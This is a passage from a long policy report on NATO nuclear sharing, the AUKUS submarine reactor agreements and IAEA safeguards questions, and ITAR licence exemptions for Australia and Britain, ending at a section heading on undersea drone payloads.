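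Russia has nevertheless repeatedly accused NATO of violating both articles over the past decade or so. Its position became harder to maintain in 2023, when Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus and train Belarusian crews. He pointed out that the United States had done this for decades and said that Russia would do the same "without violating our obligations". The same reasoning would seem to apply to NATO's arrangements with countries such as Belgium.

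### Do bombs abroad add to deterrence?

Supporters of sharing usually say that weapons on an ally's soil make an American promise more believable. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) tested this claim against the historical record. They distinguish two ways to make a promise credible. Leaders can tie their hands, for example with a public defense treaty, because breaking it would damage their reputations. Or they can sink costs by spending money and effort in advance, for example on a foreign base with vaults and bombs.

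One study, using a new dataset of nuclear weapons stationed abroad from 1950 to 2000, found that states formally allied with a nuclear power suffered fewer attacks. According to PoliSciData's summary of the results, stationing weapons on the ally's territory did not make the commitment any more credible. This evidence suggests that the alliance itself deterred attacks and that the weapons' presence had no detectable additional effect.

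The finding is useful but limited, partly because the United States did not place its weapons at random. If it sent them to the allies in most danger, such as West Germany, those allies might have suffered more attacks without them, and a comparison with safer allies would hide the benefit. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but rarely remove it. Attacks on the allies of nuclear powers were also uncommon, so a modest extra effect would be hard to detect. Some deployments were secret and could not deter enemies who did not know about them.

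The United States may also use the weapons to assure allies and maintain its influence. Sorg, in a dissertation using a separate dataset of American nuclear deployments, found support for this view and no support for the idea that deterrence explains where the weapons are placed. This would fit the origins of the Nuclear Planning Group. An ally that feels included has less reason to build its own bomb, and Fuhrmann and Sechser's study was not designed to measure that effect.

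### Hosts and bombs in 2026

After the Cold War the United States withdrew all its ground-launched and naval tactical weapons from Europe and left about 700 bombs. It had reduced these to 480 by 2000 and to about 180 by 2007. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, put the number at about 100. The Federation of American Scientists, the research group where they work, gives a range of 100 to 120 on another page and adds Britain as a possible sixth host. The governments publish no figures, so all of these are estimates. The group's 2023 estimates for each base show how the bombs were divided:

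| Base | Estimated bombs, 2023 | Who would deliver them |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel, Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian aircraft |
| Volkel, Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch aircraft |
| Büchel, Germany | 10–15 | German aircraft |
| Ghedi, Italy | 10–15 | Italian aircraft |
| Aviano, Italy | 20–30 | American aircraft |
| Incirlik, Turkey | 20–30 | American aircraft flown in during a crisis |

Only about half of the bombs were at bases where an ally's aircraft would carry them. Turkey hosts bombs but has only a reserve role in delivering them, and it does not allow the United States to base bombers permanently at Incirlik.

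The bombs are a new model, the B61-12, which uses a modified version of an older B61 warhead and adds a guided tail kit that makes it more accurate. In January 2025 Jill Hruby, head of the American warhead agency, said the new bombs were "fully forward deployed", as The EurAsian Times' *Nuclear Armageddon! U.S. Forward Deploys Its ‘Most Dangerous’ B61-12 Air-Dropped Gravity Bombs* reported. Older aircraft cannot use the guidance system and would drop the B61-12 much like earlier B61s. Every host except Turkey has bought the F-35A, an American stealth fighter that can use the guidance system.

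Britain plans the largest change of any participating country. In June 2025 it announced that it would buy 12 F-35As and join NATO's nuclear mission, with American bombs in American custody. The RAF had given up its air-delivered nuclear role in 1998, when it retired the British WE.177 bomb. Although Britain has its own warheads, it would return to something like Project E, this time to add a smaller option to its submarine force. The 2026 Defence Investment Plan confirmed the role but gave no number of aircraft, according to Libertad Digital's *El Reino Unido comprará cazas F35A, certificados para lanzar bombas nucleares* (2026). By August, El Español's *Reino Unido recupera el 'brazo nuclear' de la RAF* (2026) was reporting a purchase of at least 12.

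It is less clear how soon these aircraft could do the job. 45eNord.ca's *Le Royaume-Uni « n'a pas acheté » de F-35A pour un rôle nucléaire* (2026) quotes Air Vice-Marshal Jim Beck, the RAF's director of capability and programmes, who said in July that Britain had bought the jets for its training unit and that the nuclear role was a separate matter. Aviation Week's *UK Still Exploring Requirements For Nuclear F-35A Mission* reported that the government was still working out fleet size and refueling. Britain's own tankers lack the rigid boom needed to refuel the F-35A. A dozen aircraft used to train pilots would make a limited nuclear force, so for now the decision is probably more valuable as a political signal than as a military capability.

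American nuclear bombs may already be back in Britain. Alberque argues in *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath* that the United States flew B61-12 bombs to Lakenheath, an American-run base in eastern England, between 15 and 18 July 2025. They would be the first there since the United States removed the last ones in 2008. The base once held 110 bombs in 33 underground vaults, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK Seeks to Boost Nuclear Capability*. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Incomplete Upgrades at RAF Lakenheath Raise Questions About Suspected US Nuclear Deployment* notes that budget documents cast doubt on whether the necessary work was finished, and satellite images showed new fencing going up around ten shelters, although the budget had provided for 22. The flights are good evidence of preparation and fairly good evidence of a delivery. American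 aircraft would carry these bombs, so their return would make Britain a host again without giving the RAF a role in using them.

Other allies want to join NATO nuclear sharing. On 2 June 2026, *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* (Höller, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Washington was open to basing nuclear-capable aircraft in more countries, though no agreement was imminent. Poland and Lithuania confirmed the next day that they were discussing a larger role in nuclear deterrence (ABC News, *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence*, 2026). Two weeks later, the Nuclear Planning Group agreed to modernize NATO's nuclear capabilities and strengthen its planning (Arab News, *NATO says it agrees to modernize nuclear capabilities*, 2026).

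Finland's parliament voted 125 to 61 that same week to lift the country's ban on nuclear weapons, which would let allies move them through Finnish territory. Investor.bg's *НАТО ще модернизира ядрените си способности и ще подобрява планирането* also cites unnamed sources who denied any talks on stationing American weapons in more countries and described such steps as preparation for a crisis. China Military Online's *NATO may accelerate forward deployment of nuclear forces* (2026) warned that wider sharing would raise the risk of nuclear conflict.

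Poland has gone furthest. In November 2026 UNN's *Polish pilots will be trained to operate F-35s equipped with nuclear bombs* relayed a Gazeta Wyborcza report that Warsaw had applied to join the program for nuclear-capable aircraft. Polish pilots would train with American bombs, which would stay in another country. iDNES.cz's *Polsko míří k jaderným zbraním, s USA jedná o výcviku pilotů* cited an unnamed NATO source who said the alliance was waiting for Washington's final decision.

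Both reports attribute the limit on storage to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That is odd, because the treaty's rules are the same for Poland as for Germany, which has hosted American bombs for as long as the treaty has been in force. A more specific obstacle is the NATO-Russia Founding Act of 1997, in which NATO declared "no intention, no plan, and no reason" to store nuclear weapons in its newer member states. Several analysts think that promise lapsed when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Even if NATO dropped it, Poland would still have no vaults and no American munitions squadron to guard the weapons, though Defence24 points out that it has the right aircraft.

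## Submarine reactors from HMS Dreadnought to AUKUS

The United States keeps custody of its nuclear bombs in Europe, but a supplier can hardly do the same with a submarine reactor, which runs for months at sea under another navy's crew. The supplier has to hand the reactor over and decide beforehand how much the new owner may learn about it. The United States has agreed to transfer reactors to two countries, Britain in 1958 and Australia in 2024.

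### One reactor for HMS Dreadnought

Britain was designing its own submarine reactor in the 1950s, but the work went slowly. The US Navy had had a nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, at sea since 1955. Article III of the Mutual Defense Agreement, printed in the UK Government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), gave Britain a faster route. It let the US government authorize "a person", which the treaty defined to include companies, to sell Britain one complete submarine propulsion plant with agreed spare parts. Westinghouse, which built the S5W reactor for the US Navy, sold the plant, and Rolls-Royce acted for the British government.

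This suited Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the American naval reactor program and guarded it jealously. He would rather sell Britain a finished plant than have his engineers spend years helping with a British design. He insisted that the two companies deal directly with each other, and he expected Britain to manage on its own afterwards.

Under the treaty, Britain could receive the classified information it needed for the "design, manufacture and operation" of the plant, including its safety features. For ten years it could also buy replacement cores and enriched uranium, at the price the Atomic Energy Commission charged American customers. The two countries would exchange classified methods for reprocessing the used fuel to recover the uranium left in it. In return, Britain agreed to cover any damage the plant caused after leaving the United States, even if the fault lay in the American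 design.

Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in October 1960 and commissioned it in 1963, with an American reactor in a British hull. Rolls-Royce then used what it had learned to develop a British plant. A prototype started up at Dounreay in Scotland in 1965, and HMS Valiant, the first submarine with a British-built reactor, entered service the next year. Britain has made its own naval reactors ever since, although the latest design again draws on American technology.

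The United States had therefore sold Britain a complete reactor and much of the knowledge needed to build the next one. This carried little proliferation risk because Britain already had nuclear weapons and its own enrichment plant. Australia has neither, so the United States and Britain could not simply copy the 1958 terms.

### From announcement to plan, 2021–2023

The AUKUS partners announced on 15 September 2021 that their first project would be the Australian submarines, which would carry only conventional weapons. Australia dropped a contract with France for twelve diesel-electric submarines, and France briefly recalled its ambassadors from Canberra and Washington. The partners had not yet chosen a design. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), they gave themselves 18 months to find "an optimal pathway".

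Australian officials could not study the options properly without classified reactor data, which they could not receive under American law. The three governments therefore signed a temporary agreement in Canberra on 22 November 2021, published as the UK Government's *Agreement … for the Exchange of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* (2021). It let them share information on how to design, build, test, run, maintain and repair a naval reactor plant, including the support facilities on shore, but did not provide for the transfer of reactors or fuel.

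The agreement also restricted the information to a small group. The heads of the American and British naval reactor programs and the top official of Australia's defence department controlled every exchange. Neither rank nor an ordinary security clearance entitled anyone to see the data, and each partner had to tell the others how it was using the information it received. No partner could pass another's information to a fourth country, and the text made no exception for cases where the other partner consented. The agreement took effect in February 2022 and would have expired by the end of 2025.

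The leaders presented their plan on 13 March 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026) sets out its main stages:

- Australian sailors and shipyard workers would train with the American and British navies and their suppliers, starting in 2023.
- From 2027, up to four American submarines and one British submarine would operate in rotation from HMAS Stirling, a naval base near Perth, under their own commanders.
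- The United States would sell Australia three Virginia-class attack submarines, in fiscal years 2032, 2035 and 2038, and could sell two more if later stages ran late.
- Britain and Australia would each build a new class, SSN-AUKUS, from a British design with American technology. Britain would receive its first in the late 2030s and Australia in the early 2040s.

Australia would have eight nuclear-powered submarines by the mid-2050s. Baird Maritime's *FACTBOX* puts the cost at A$368 billion over three decades. That includes about $3 billion each that Australia promised to the American and British submarine industries. The payments to American yards listed by the Congressional Research Service total about $2 billion by the end of 2025, and press reports describe the latest as non-refundable. Unlike Britain, which paid for a reactor in 1958, Australia is also paying to expand its suppliers'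 factories so that they might eventually be able to provide a submarine.

### The 2024 agreement and its route through Congress

The 2023 plan needed a new legal agreement because the one then in force covered only information. The partners signed the new agreement in Washington on 5 August 2024, and the UK Government published the full text as *Agreement … for cooperation related to Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2024).

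President Biden sent the agreement to Congress two days later under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which governs nuclear cooperation agreements with other countries. The President has to make the same security finding as in 1958. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreement must also contain guarantees that include lasting safeguards, physical security, a ban on transferring items without American consent, and a right to reclaim them if the recipient explodes a nuclear device. The substantial progress test does not apply to reactors, so Australia could qualify although its only reactor is a small research reactor.

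Congress then had sixty days in session to object. In 1958 it could stop an agreement with a concurrent resolution, but it must now pass a joint resolution, which the President can veto, so opponents would probably need two-thirds of each house. Congress did not block the agreement, and it entered into force on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump's inauguration.

The main differences from the 1958 sale concern the fuel:

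| Subject | Britain, 1958 | Australia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | One complete plant with spare parts | Plants for the submarines planned under AUKUS |
| Fresh fuel | Enriched uranium and replacement cores for ten years | Highly enriched uranium inside welded power units |
| Used fuel | Britain could reprocess it, with American information on how to do so | Australia must store and dispose of it, and may not reprocess it |
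| Liability | All damage after the plant left the United States | Nuclear risks, including those from design and manufacture |

A power unit is the part of the plant that contains the chain reaction. Australia will receive each one complete and welded shut, with the fuel already inside, and the crew will never have to open it to refuel. Anyone who wanted the uranium would have to take the submarine out of service, cut open the reactor and chemically separate the uranium from the rest of the fuel. Once the reactor had run, the fuel would also be dangerously radioactive. The weld also protects the suppliers' knowledge of how to build a fuel core, which is among their most valuable naval secrets.

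Other articles restrict how Australia could get nuclear material or technology without opening the welded reactor units. Australia may not enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess used fuel for naval propulsion. It may not fuel its submarines from any source other than Britain or the United States unless all three governments agree. The two suppliers may not send it information important for building or running an enrichment or reprocessing plant. These rules keep Australia away from the technology that would bring it closest to a bomb, but they also make it depend on Britain or the United States for every future reactor.

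Australia is to receive the reactor sealed, but the rules on other information are looser. Article III lets the partners share whatever they determine is necessary for designing, manufacturing, operating, maintaining and disposing of naval reactor plants. In principle, Australia could learn a good deal about making the equipment around the fuel. But sharing is optional under the article, which says only that each party "may" share, so any partner can withhold its secrets. In an accompanying understanding that is not legally binding, the governments say that Britain and the United States should not "unreasonably withhold" information or equipment from Australia. They also say that cooperation must not harm the suppliers' ability to meet their own military requirements, which would give either supplier a defensible reason to refuse.

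A security annex covers people, computers and buildings. An Australian engineer needs an ordinary security clearance and separate approval for access to naval reactor information. Computers that handle the information must meet the standards of the American naval reactor program, even in Australia or Britain. If someone loses a document, the country where the loss occurred must investigate at once, and the recipient must tell its partners. Australia has to adopt American security standards in detail, whereas Britain had to promise in 1958 not to let its own standards fall.

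Australia also carries most of the nuclear liability. It must indemnify the suppliers against claims, including those by third parties, arising from the radioactive, toxic or explosive properties of the nuclear material. This applies even if the cause lies in how the suppliers designed or built the reactor. For a submarine that has served in the US Navy, the indemnity begins only at the transfer, so it would not cover an accident during American service. The suppliers told Australia that they intend to apply the same quality controls as for their own reactors, but they give no warranty.

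Any of the three governments can end the agreement with a year's notice. If one ends or seriously breaches it, the others may each demand the return or destruction of what they supplied. On that wording, the United States could not use this clause to reclaim its reactors after ending the agreement itself. A separate article lets Britain and the United States demand everything back if Australia seriously breaches or withdraws from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or its safeguards agreements, or if it explodes a nuclear device.

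Otherwise the agreement lasts until 31 December 2075, but an Australian submarine delivered in the mid-2050s with the same 33-year life as a new Virginia-class boat would serve until the late 2080s. The rules on safeguards, security and liability continue after the agreement expires, but further supplies would need a new legal basis.

### The Article 14 problem

To check that Australia keeps its NPT promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. They compare Australia's records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to make sure nothing has moved between visits.

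Submarine fuel is difficult to check in this way. It is weapons-grade uranium, which contains well over 90 percent uranium-235. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and outside experts believe a submarine core contains several hundred kilograms. A submarine may also be at sea for months, and its owner will not say where it is. Even in port, precise measurements of the core could reveal the suppliers' design.

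The NPT bans nuclear explosives and requires safeguards on peaceful activities, but by design it does not ban military uses such as submarine propulsion. Article 14 of Australia's safeguards agreement therefore allows Australia to remove material from ordinary safeguards while using it for a permitted military purpose. Australia must first inform the IAEA, declare that the material will not be used in weapons, and agree with the agency on how long the exemption will last and what Australia will report. Ordinary safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

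No country had completed an arrangement of this kind before Australia asked to begin negotiations in March 2023, so the agency has no model to copy. Under the 2024 agreement, the arrangement must be in place before either supplier transfers any nuclear material. If the talks were still going on in 2032, the United States could not deliver the first submarine, even if it had one to spare.

Britain and the United States also have a say in the arrangement Australia is negotiating with the IAEA. Before Australia can conclude it, the three countries must reach a "shared view" that the text protects their secrets and does not unduly interfere with the submarines. The partners have agreed to keep naval nuclear propulsion information from the IAEA. They promise to give inspectors any other information and access they need, but the agency must verify the fuel without learning the core's design. Inspectors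 could, for example, put their own seals on a power unit before it goes into a submarine and check them when it comes out. That would give good evidence about the unit as a whole but much less about the exact amount of uranium inside.

Many critics accept that Australia is unlikely to build a bomb but worry about the precedent. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, has warned that another country could start a naval reactor program, cite Article 14 and remove highly enriched uranium from inspection. That country might have the material for months before the agency suspected anything. The United States had long tried to reduce the use of such uranium around the world, and critics think supplying tonnes of it to a state without nuclear weapons undermines that effort.

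China makes the same objection more harshly. Its state news agency Xinhua calls the submarine project a serious proliferation risk. Chinese diplomats have argued at the IAEA that Article 14 was never meant to cover weapons-grade uranium that nuclear-weapon states transfer to a non-nuclear-weapon state, and that all the agency's members should decide the matter together. China also warns that AUKUS could start a regional arms race, according to The Straits Times' *Australia criticises US Congressional Budget Office over AUKUS comments*.

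The partners reply that the NPT permits naval propulsion and that Article 14 does not distinguish between imported and domestically made fuel. They also point to the sealed units, the ban on enrichment and reprocessing, and Australia's acceptance of the IAEA's wider inspection powers under an additional protocol. They say they want the agency to be able to confirm throughout the program that nobody has diverted material to weapons.

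The AUKUS partners have the better legal case. China has its own interest in objecting, since the submarines are partly meant to counter its navy, but that does not make the worry about precedent wrong. Australia's case is reassuring in one respect, because importing sealed reactors does not give a country an enrichment plant. A country that enriched its own uranium for submarines would be more dangerous, and it could cite the same safeguards provision. The strength of the precedent therefore depends largely on the terms the IAEA sets. Few potential proliferators could meet terms that required sealed foreign fuel and inspections before and after use. But if the agency relied mainly on Australia's good record, other governments would claim to have good records too.

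### Deliveries by late 2026

The Trump administration initially put the whole plan in doubt. In June 2025 the press reported that the Pentagon was reviewing AUKUS under its policy chief, Elbridge Colby. He had earlier argued that American industry could not build enough submarines even for American needs. In December officials affirmed their support for AUKUS but did not publish the review. The Congressional Research Service quotes a press report that officials had to rewrite the first version of the review to match Trump's enthusiasm for the deal. *The Dooming Of AUKUS*, a hostile opinion article in Eurasia Review, says Colby later described AUKUS as a practical arrangement involving "the eventual sale of our crown jewels".

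On 26 July 2025, while the Pentagon's review was still under way, the British and Australian defence ministers signed a fifty-year treaty at Geelong, near Melbourne, covering the design, construction, operation and disposal of SSN-AUKUS submarines. The 2024 agreement had left room for bilateral arrangements of this kind. The two countries' commitment under the treaty did not depend on the outcome of the review, but they still depend on the United States because the design uses American technology and is subject to American consent rules.

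The British work has since passed some early milestones. The preliminary design review ended on 1 July 2026, three months early (Langford, 2026, *New nuclear sub design review finished ahead of schedule*), and in September Britain confirmed that production would begin in 2027 (Thomas, 2026, *UK confirms SSN-AUKUS will start production in 2027*). Britain's program for producing reactor cores, which has to supply both its own submarines and Australia's, is a greater worry. A 2025 British government report, using 2024 data, rated it red, which means that successful delivery appears unachievable without major changes.

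On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers met in Singapore and agreed that Australia would buy three in-service Virginia-class submarines from the United States, instead of the two used boats and one new one previously planned. According to the official statement, quoted in Baird Maritime's *US to sell three in-service submarines to Australia under amended AUKUS plan*, the change would simplify supplies, operation and maintenance and make better use of money. Sailors and technicians will find three similar boats easier to look after. The new boat would have been a later and larger version.

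Australia will probably get fewer years of service in exchange. The Congressional Research Service had expected the two used boats to have 18 to 27 years left and the new one to have its full 33. If the third boat is now about as old as the other two, Australia loses 6 to 15 years of service. The change also does little to ease the American shortage. gCaptain's *AUKUS Ministers Commit to 2027 Sub Base* (2026) points out that the US Navy gives up a submarine for every one Australia receives, whatever its age.

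The rotations from Western Australia are due to start sooner. On 26 October 2026 the Pentagon named USS Colorado as the first American submarine for the force (Ceder, 2026, *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West*). It reached HMAS Stirling the next day for about a month of maintenance and, according to UA.News' *Rear Adm. Cavano*, should return at the end of 2027 to begin the first rotation. The British submarine HMS Anson had completed a maintenance period in Australia earlier in 2026. The rotating submarines will remain under American and British command.

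The United States had also begun spending on the sale itself. Calea Europeană's *AUKUS* reports a first major contract, worth $197 million, for the shipbuilder General Dynamics Electric Boat to do the engineering and design work for transferring submarine technology to Australia. Options could raise the contract's value to $930 million. The money comes from Australia's contribution.

### Can the United States spare three submarines?

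The US Navy has ordered about two Virginia-class submarines a year since 2011, but its shipyards have never delivered at that rate. Since 2022 they have delivered 1.1 or 1.2 a year, so the backlog grows by almost one submarine each year. The navy wants to reach 2.0 a year for its own needs and then 2.33, which would let the yards replace the boats sold to Australia and reduce the backlog.

The three submarines for Australia equal about 2.7 years of total US output at 1.1 boats a year, and would equal about 1.3 years at 2.33. But only the third of a boat a year above 2.0 is available for replacements, so the yards would need about nine years to replace the three submarines, even if they used none of that margin to reduce the backlog.

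The American navy already has fewer attack submarines than it wants, with 49 at the start of fiscal year 2026 against a goal of 66. The Congressional Research Service cites a navy projection of 47 in 2030 and 50 in 2032, before any sales to Australia. Earlier estimates suggested that the sales would reduce the American force until some time in the 2040s. In November 2026 the Congressional Budget Office warned that the effect could last through 2060. According to UA.News' *US warned of fleet reduction due to submarine sales to Australia*, the office found that a Virginia-class submarine now takes 10 or 11 years to build, compared with five or six in the 2000s.

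Richard Marles, the Australian defence minister, answered that the office was wrong and that American production was "absolutely increasing". The head of the Australian Submarine Agency told the Senate that the build rate had risen by 10 percent in 2026 and should rise by another 10 percent in 2027. But Head Topics' *US Virginia-class submarine production stays at 1.1 per year despite AUKUS claims* cites a Pentagon official and another person with access to the figures, who said the rolling average was still 1.1 submarines per year in the September quarter. A senior Pentagon official had told Congress in July that "the rate has not moved".

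These statements may describe different things, because a yard can do more work on unfinished submarines for several years before it completes them any faster. The acting Navy Secretary said in November that the workforce was almost large enough for two boats a year. If output rises from 1.1 boats a year by 10 percent annually, it would reach about 1.9 in 2032, close to the navy's forecast of two, and pass 2.33 in about 2034. Marles's optimism could therefore prove justified, but that would require eight years of steady improvement from an industry whose deliveries have barely improved since 2022.

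The shortage also affects whether the sale can legally go ahead. Congress authorised the sale in the AUKUS Submarine Transfer Authorization Act, which it passed in December 2023 as part of the annual defense act. At least 270 days before each transfer, the President must certify to Congress that it will not degrade American undersea capabilities. He must also certify that the United States is investing enough in building and maintaining submarines to meet its own needs and those of AUKUS, and that Australia is ready to host and operate the boat. The United States can decline to sell without paying a penalty.

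For a sale in fiscal year 2032, the certificate would be due during 2031. The president elected in 2028 would have to sign it, so Trump's support in 2025 and 2026 does not guarantee the sale. The test leaves that president considerable discretion, because "capabilities" need not mean the number of boats. The president could argue that an Australian submarine near the South China Sea, supported by a new base and shipyard in Western Australia, makes up for one that leaves the American fleet. The president could also reasonably refuse on the grounds that a fleet of 50 is already short of the goal of 66.

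The first argument depends on how Australia would use the submarines in a war. Australia would command them, and in 2023 Marles said that it had not promised to support the United States in a conflict with China. The Congressional Research Service has therefore examined an alternative in which the United States builds up to eight extra Virginia-class submarines but keeps them in its own navy and operates them from Australian bases. Australia would spend its money on other forces that both countries could use. Like the European countries with American squadrons at their air bases, Australia would host weapons that it could not order into action.

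American planners would find that attractive because they would keep the submarines and still gain the bases. Australia would lose what it most wants from AUKUS, a nuclear-powered submarine fleet of its own. Some Australians would rather give up the project altogether. According to Xinhua, an independent inquiry in Canberra called for an immediate end to the submarine cooperation on 4 November 2026, describing it as the riskiest and most expensive defence decision in the country's history.

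The rotations are likely to go ahead whatever happens to the sales, because they let the United States keep all its submarines and repair them much closer to China. This also weakens Australia's bargaining position. Once the base is working, the United States will already have one of the main benefits of AUKUS, and the first sale will be due when the American fleet has barely begun to grow again.

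## Defense trade without licenses under AUKUS

Australia will receive submarine reactors under a separate agreement, but allies get most American military technology through ordinary trade, which the State Department licenses case by case. The department's rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), cover everything on the US Munitions List, including technical data such as drawings. An American company normally needs a license or other written approval to export anything on the list, even to a close ally, or to help a foreign customer use it. The customer then needs American permission to pass the item to anyone else.

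In 2024 the United States stopped requiring export licenses for much of its defense trade with Australia and Britain. The exemption was meant mainly to help Pillar II of AUKUS, the three countries' joint work on advanced technology such as undersea drones, hypersonic weapons and artificial intelligence.

### What Australia and Britain had to change

*AUKUS States Advance Their Partnership* (2025) explains that a law Congress passed in December 2023 required the President to exempt each ally from export licensing as soon as he found that it had export controls comparable to the American ones for American-made items and had granted the United States a comparable exemption. Under the 1958 amendment, by contrast, eligibility had depended on an ally's progress in nuclear weapons.

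Australia had to change more. Its new law created three criminal offences and restricted the sharing of defence technology with foreigners even inside Australia, while letting companies share it with the United States and Britain without a licence. TRT World's *Australian law aims to enhance AUKUS tech-sharing, limits 'foreign' access* quotes Chennupati Jagadish, the president of the Australian Academy of Science, who said the draft added the two allies to Australia's backyard but "raises the fence". A third of Australia's research students came from overseas, most often from China, and he feared universities would need closed laboratories. Britain already had strict controls, and it mainly issued a general licence that lets approved companies trade with the other two countries.

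In April 2024 the State Department updated Congress on the two allies' progress but did not yet certify them (Harris, 2024, *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?*). It certified both in August, and the exemption took effect on 1 September.

### Who can trade, and what the list keeps back

Any American company can use the exemption if it is registered with the State Department's defense trade office and eligible for licenses. Australian and British companies have to become authorized users. They apply through their own government, agree to American compliance terms, and appear on an official list if they pass vetting. By the end of 2025 the list had more than 700 names, according to the U.S. State Department's final rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). If any party to a transaction is neither an authorized user nor otherwise eligible, the whole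 transaction needs another form of approval.

The excluded technologies list names the items that still need a license or another approval. The U.S. State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), the interim version of the rule, shows how technical it is. Among other things, the list keeps back:

- many rocket and missile technologies covered by the Missile Technology Control Regime, an international agreement to limit their spread, and launchers for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles;
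- the main sonar systems for detecting and locating ships and submarines, even when they are unclassified;
- classified countermeasures, such as some jamming equipment, and classified intelligence electronics;
- design and manufacturing know-how for crewed submarines, for classified payloads, and for classified ways of making underwater drones harder to detect.

The list also excludes some anti-tamper technology, which stops a buyer from taking equipment apart to learn how it works. But the State Department said this entry does not cover equipment with the protection already installed. Australia can therefore buy protected equipment without a license, but still needs one for the anti-tamper technology on the list. Similarly, the submarine reactors Australia receives will be welded shut.

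### One flight controller, two routes

Suppose an American company sells an unclassified flight control system to an Australian drone maker, which later sends it to a British company for testing. The State Department removed such systems from the missile entry on the list of excluded technologies in 2024, so the sale can qualify for the license exemption if no other entry covers the system.

| Stage | Licensed route | Exempt route |
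|---|---|---|
| Before shipping | The exporter applies to the State Department, naming the buyer and the intended use | The exporter checks the buyer's status, the excluded list and the value of the shipment |
| Decision | Officials approve or refuse | The exporter decides and answers for any mistake |
| Waiting time | Up to 45 days under the target for expedited applications | None for a license |
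| Transfer to the British company | Needs American approval, unless the license already covers it | No license if the British company is also an authorized user |
| Sale to a company in Japan | Needs American authorization | Needs American authorization |

The last row matters most for the allies' independence. The exemption removes the license requirement within the three countries, but the United States still controls onward transfer. Under the terms for authorized users, this control extends to new products that an Australian company makes from American technical data. The exemption also doesn't cover large sales that Congress has to review, or the manufacture of the most sensitive military equipment abroad.

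The original exemption applied only inside the three countries. In 2024 companies asked the State Department to extend it to international waters for tests of AUKUS equipment, which would help with submarines and undersea drones. The final rule instead added a narrower exemption for equipment that supports the three countries' armed forces. It applies to equipment originally exported under a license or other approval, and any contractor involved must be working with those forces.

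### Time saved and complaints

The State Department checked license requests for Australia and Britain over three months and found that the excluded list would have blocked the exemption for about 18 percent of them. It processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days. Australia had estimated that its own reforms would remove the need for about 900 export permits a year.

These figures suggest a reduction in paperwork, but they do not show how much time companies have saved, because the State Department did not publish an earlier average to compare with the 16.6 days. In the 18 percent figure, a license for a spare part counts as much as one for a new sonar. Not all of the other 82 percent would have qualified, since some might have involved an unapproved company or been too valuable.

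Companies told the State Department that enrolling as an authorized user was slow and burdensome, and that the three countries' lists of excluded technologies did not match. The department answered that it had simplified enrollment and was working to align the lists, but that differences in national law would prevent a perfect match. It also refused to remove the entry on submarine technology, although one commenter said the entry would disrupt both parts of AUKUS.

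Another complaint was that an American company advising Australia's defence department on classified intelligence electronics could need an American license even if it used only Australian information and sent no American equipment or data. The State Department replied that it regulates American expertise as well as hardware. But it added that a service is not classified merely because it uses classified information, so some advice of this kind may qualify for the exemption.

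A license also protects the exporter, because officials have approved the transaction in advance. Under the exemption, a company that misreads the list may break the law. The State Department acknowledged this risk when it refused to let companies decide which missile parts were meant for rockets. A large contractor can pay lawyers to check, but a small company may reasonably prefer to wait a few weeks for a license.

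British members of Parliament heard similar doubts. Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS/ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025) reports that Fred Thomas, a member of the House of Commons Defence Committee, said officials were very proud of the reform but industry was less optimistic. In April 2026 the committee concluded that Pillar II had "so far failed to deliver on its promise", according to London Loves Business' *MPs warn Aukus risks collapse amid funding delays and submarine shortages*. The committee advised ministers not to add partners until the existing three had agreed on practical projects.

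Licenses are only one obstacle to defense trade. At a February 2026 meeting, British and Australian ministers promised to address barriers involving the movement of workers, security clearances and cyber security standards, according to the UK government's *Australia-UK Defence Industry Dialogue* (2026). Even if a classified drawing can cross the border easily, an engineer still needs the right clearance to work on it.

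### Hypersonic tests

Hypersonic weapons travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way to their target. Each test flight is expensive and needs a long, empty range. In November 2024 the three governments signed an arrangement to use one another's test facilities and share technical information from the flights. They planned up to six joint test campaigns by 2028 and a funding pool of $252 million.

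The partners can learn from one another's tests under this arrangement without committing to build the same missile. The license exemption probably helps them little here, because the list of excluded technologies covers so much rocket technology. According to the State Department, the exemption also applies only to transfers made under ITAR authority, so it does not cover a government program that transfers technology under separate authority.

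### AI and autonomous systems

The first AUKUS trial of AI and autonomous systems took place in April 2023 at Upavon in southern England. Drones and ground vehicles from the three countries worked together to find and track military targets. The British government said the teams had retrained AI models while the drones were in flight and exchanged models between the countries. In a second trial in Australia later that year, the partners tested whether robotic vehicles could continue their missions under electronic and laser attack.

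The partners have also worked on software for the P-8A, a maritime patrol aircraft that all three fly. It drops floating sonar sensors called sonobuoys to listen for submarines. In December 2023 the defence ministers said common AI algorithms would process data from each country's sonobuoys.

At Upavon, the partners shared trained models and the interfaces that let different countries' machines work as one group. The P-8A project shares algorithms that can handle sonar data from all three countries, but it does not require any country to give the others its whole archive of recordings. Each country keeps its own vehicles and decides whether to use them in combat.

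The governments have published little about the terms of the exchange, such as whether a country may keep a partner's model after a trial, retrain it or see the data behind it. The word "interchange" in the British announcement could mean a brief loan or a permanent transfer. These terms matter because a country that receives only a model's outputs depends on its partner for every later improvement, while one that has the model weights and suitable data can adapt the model itself.

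### Payloads for undersea drones

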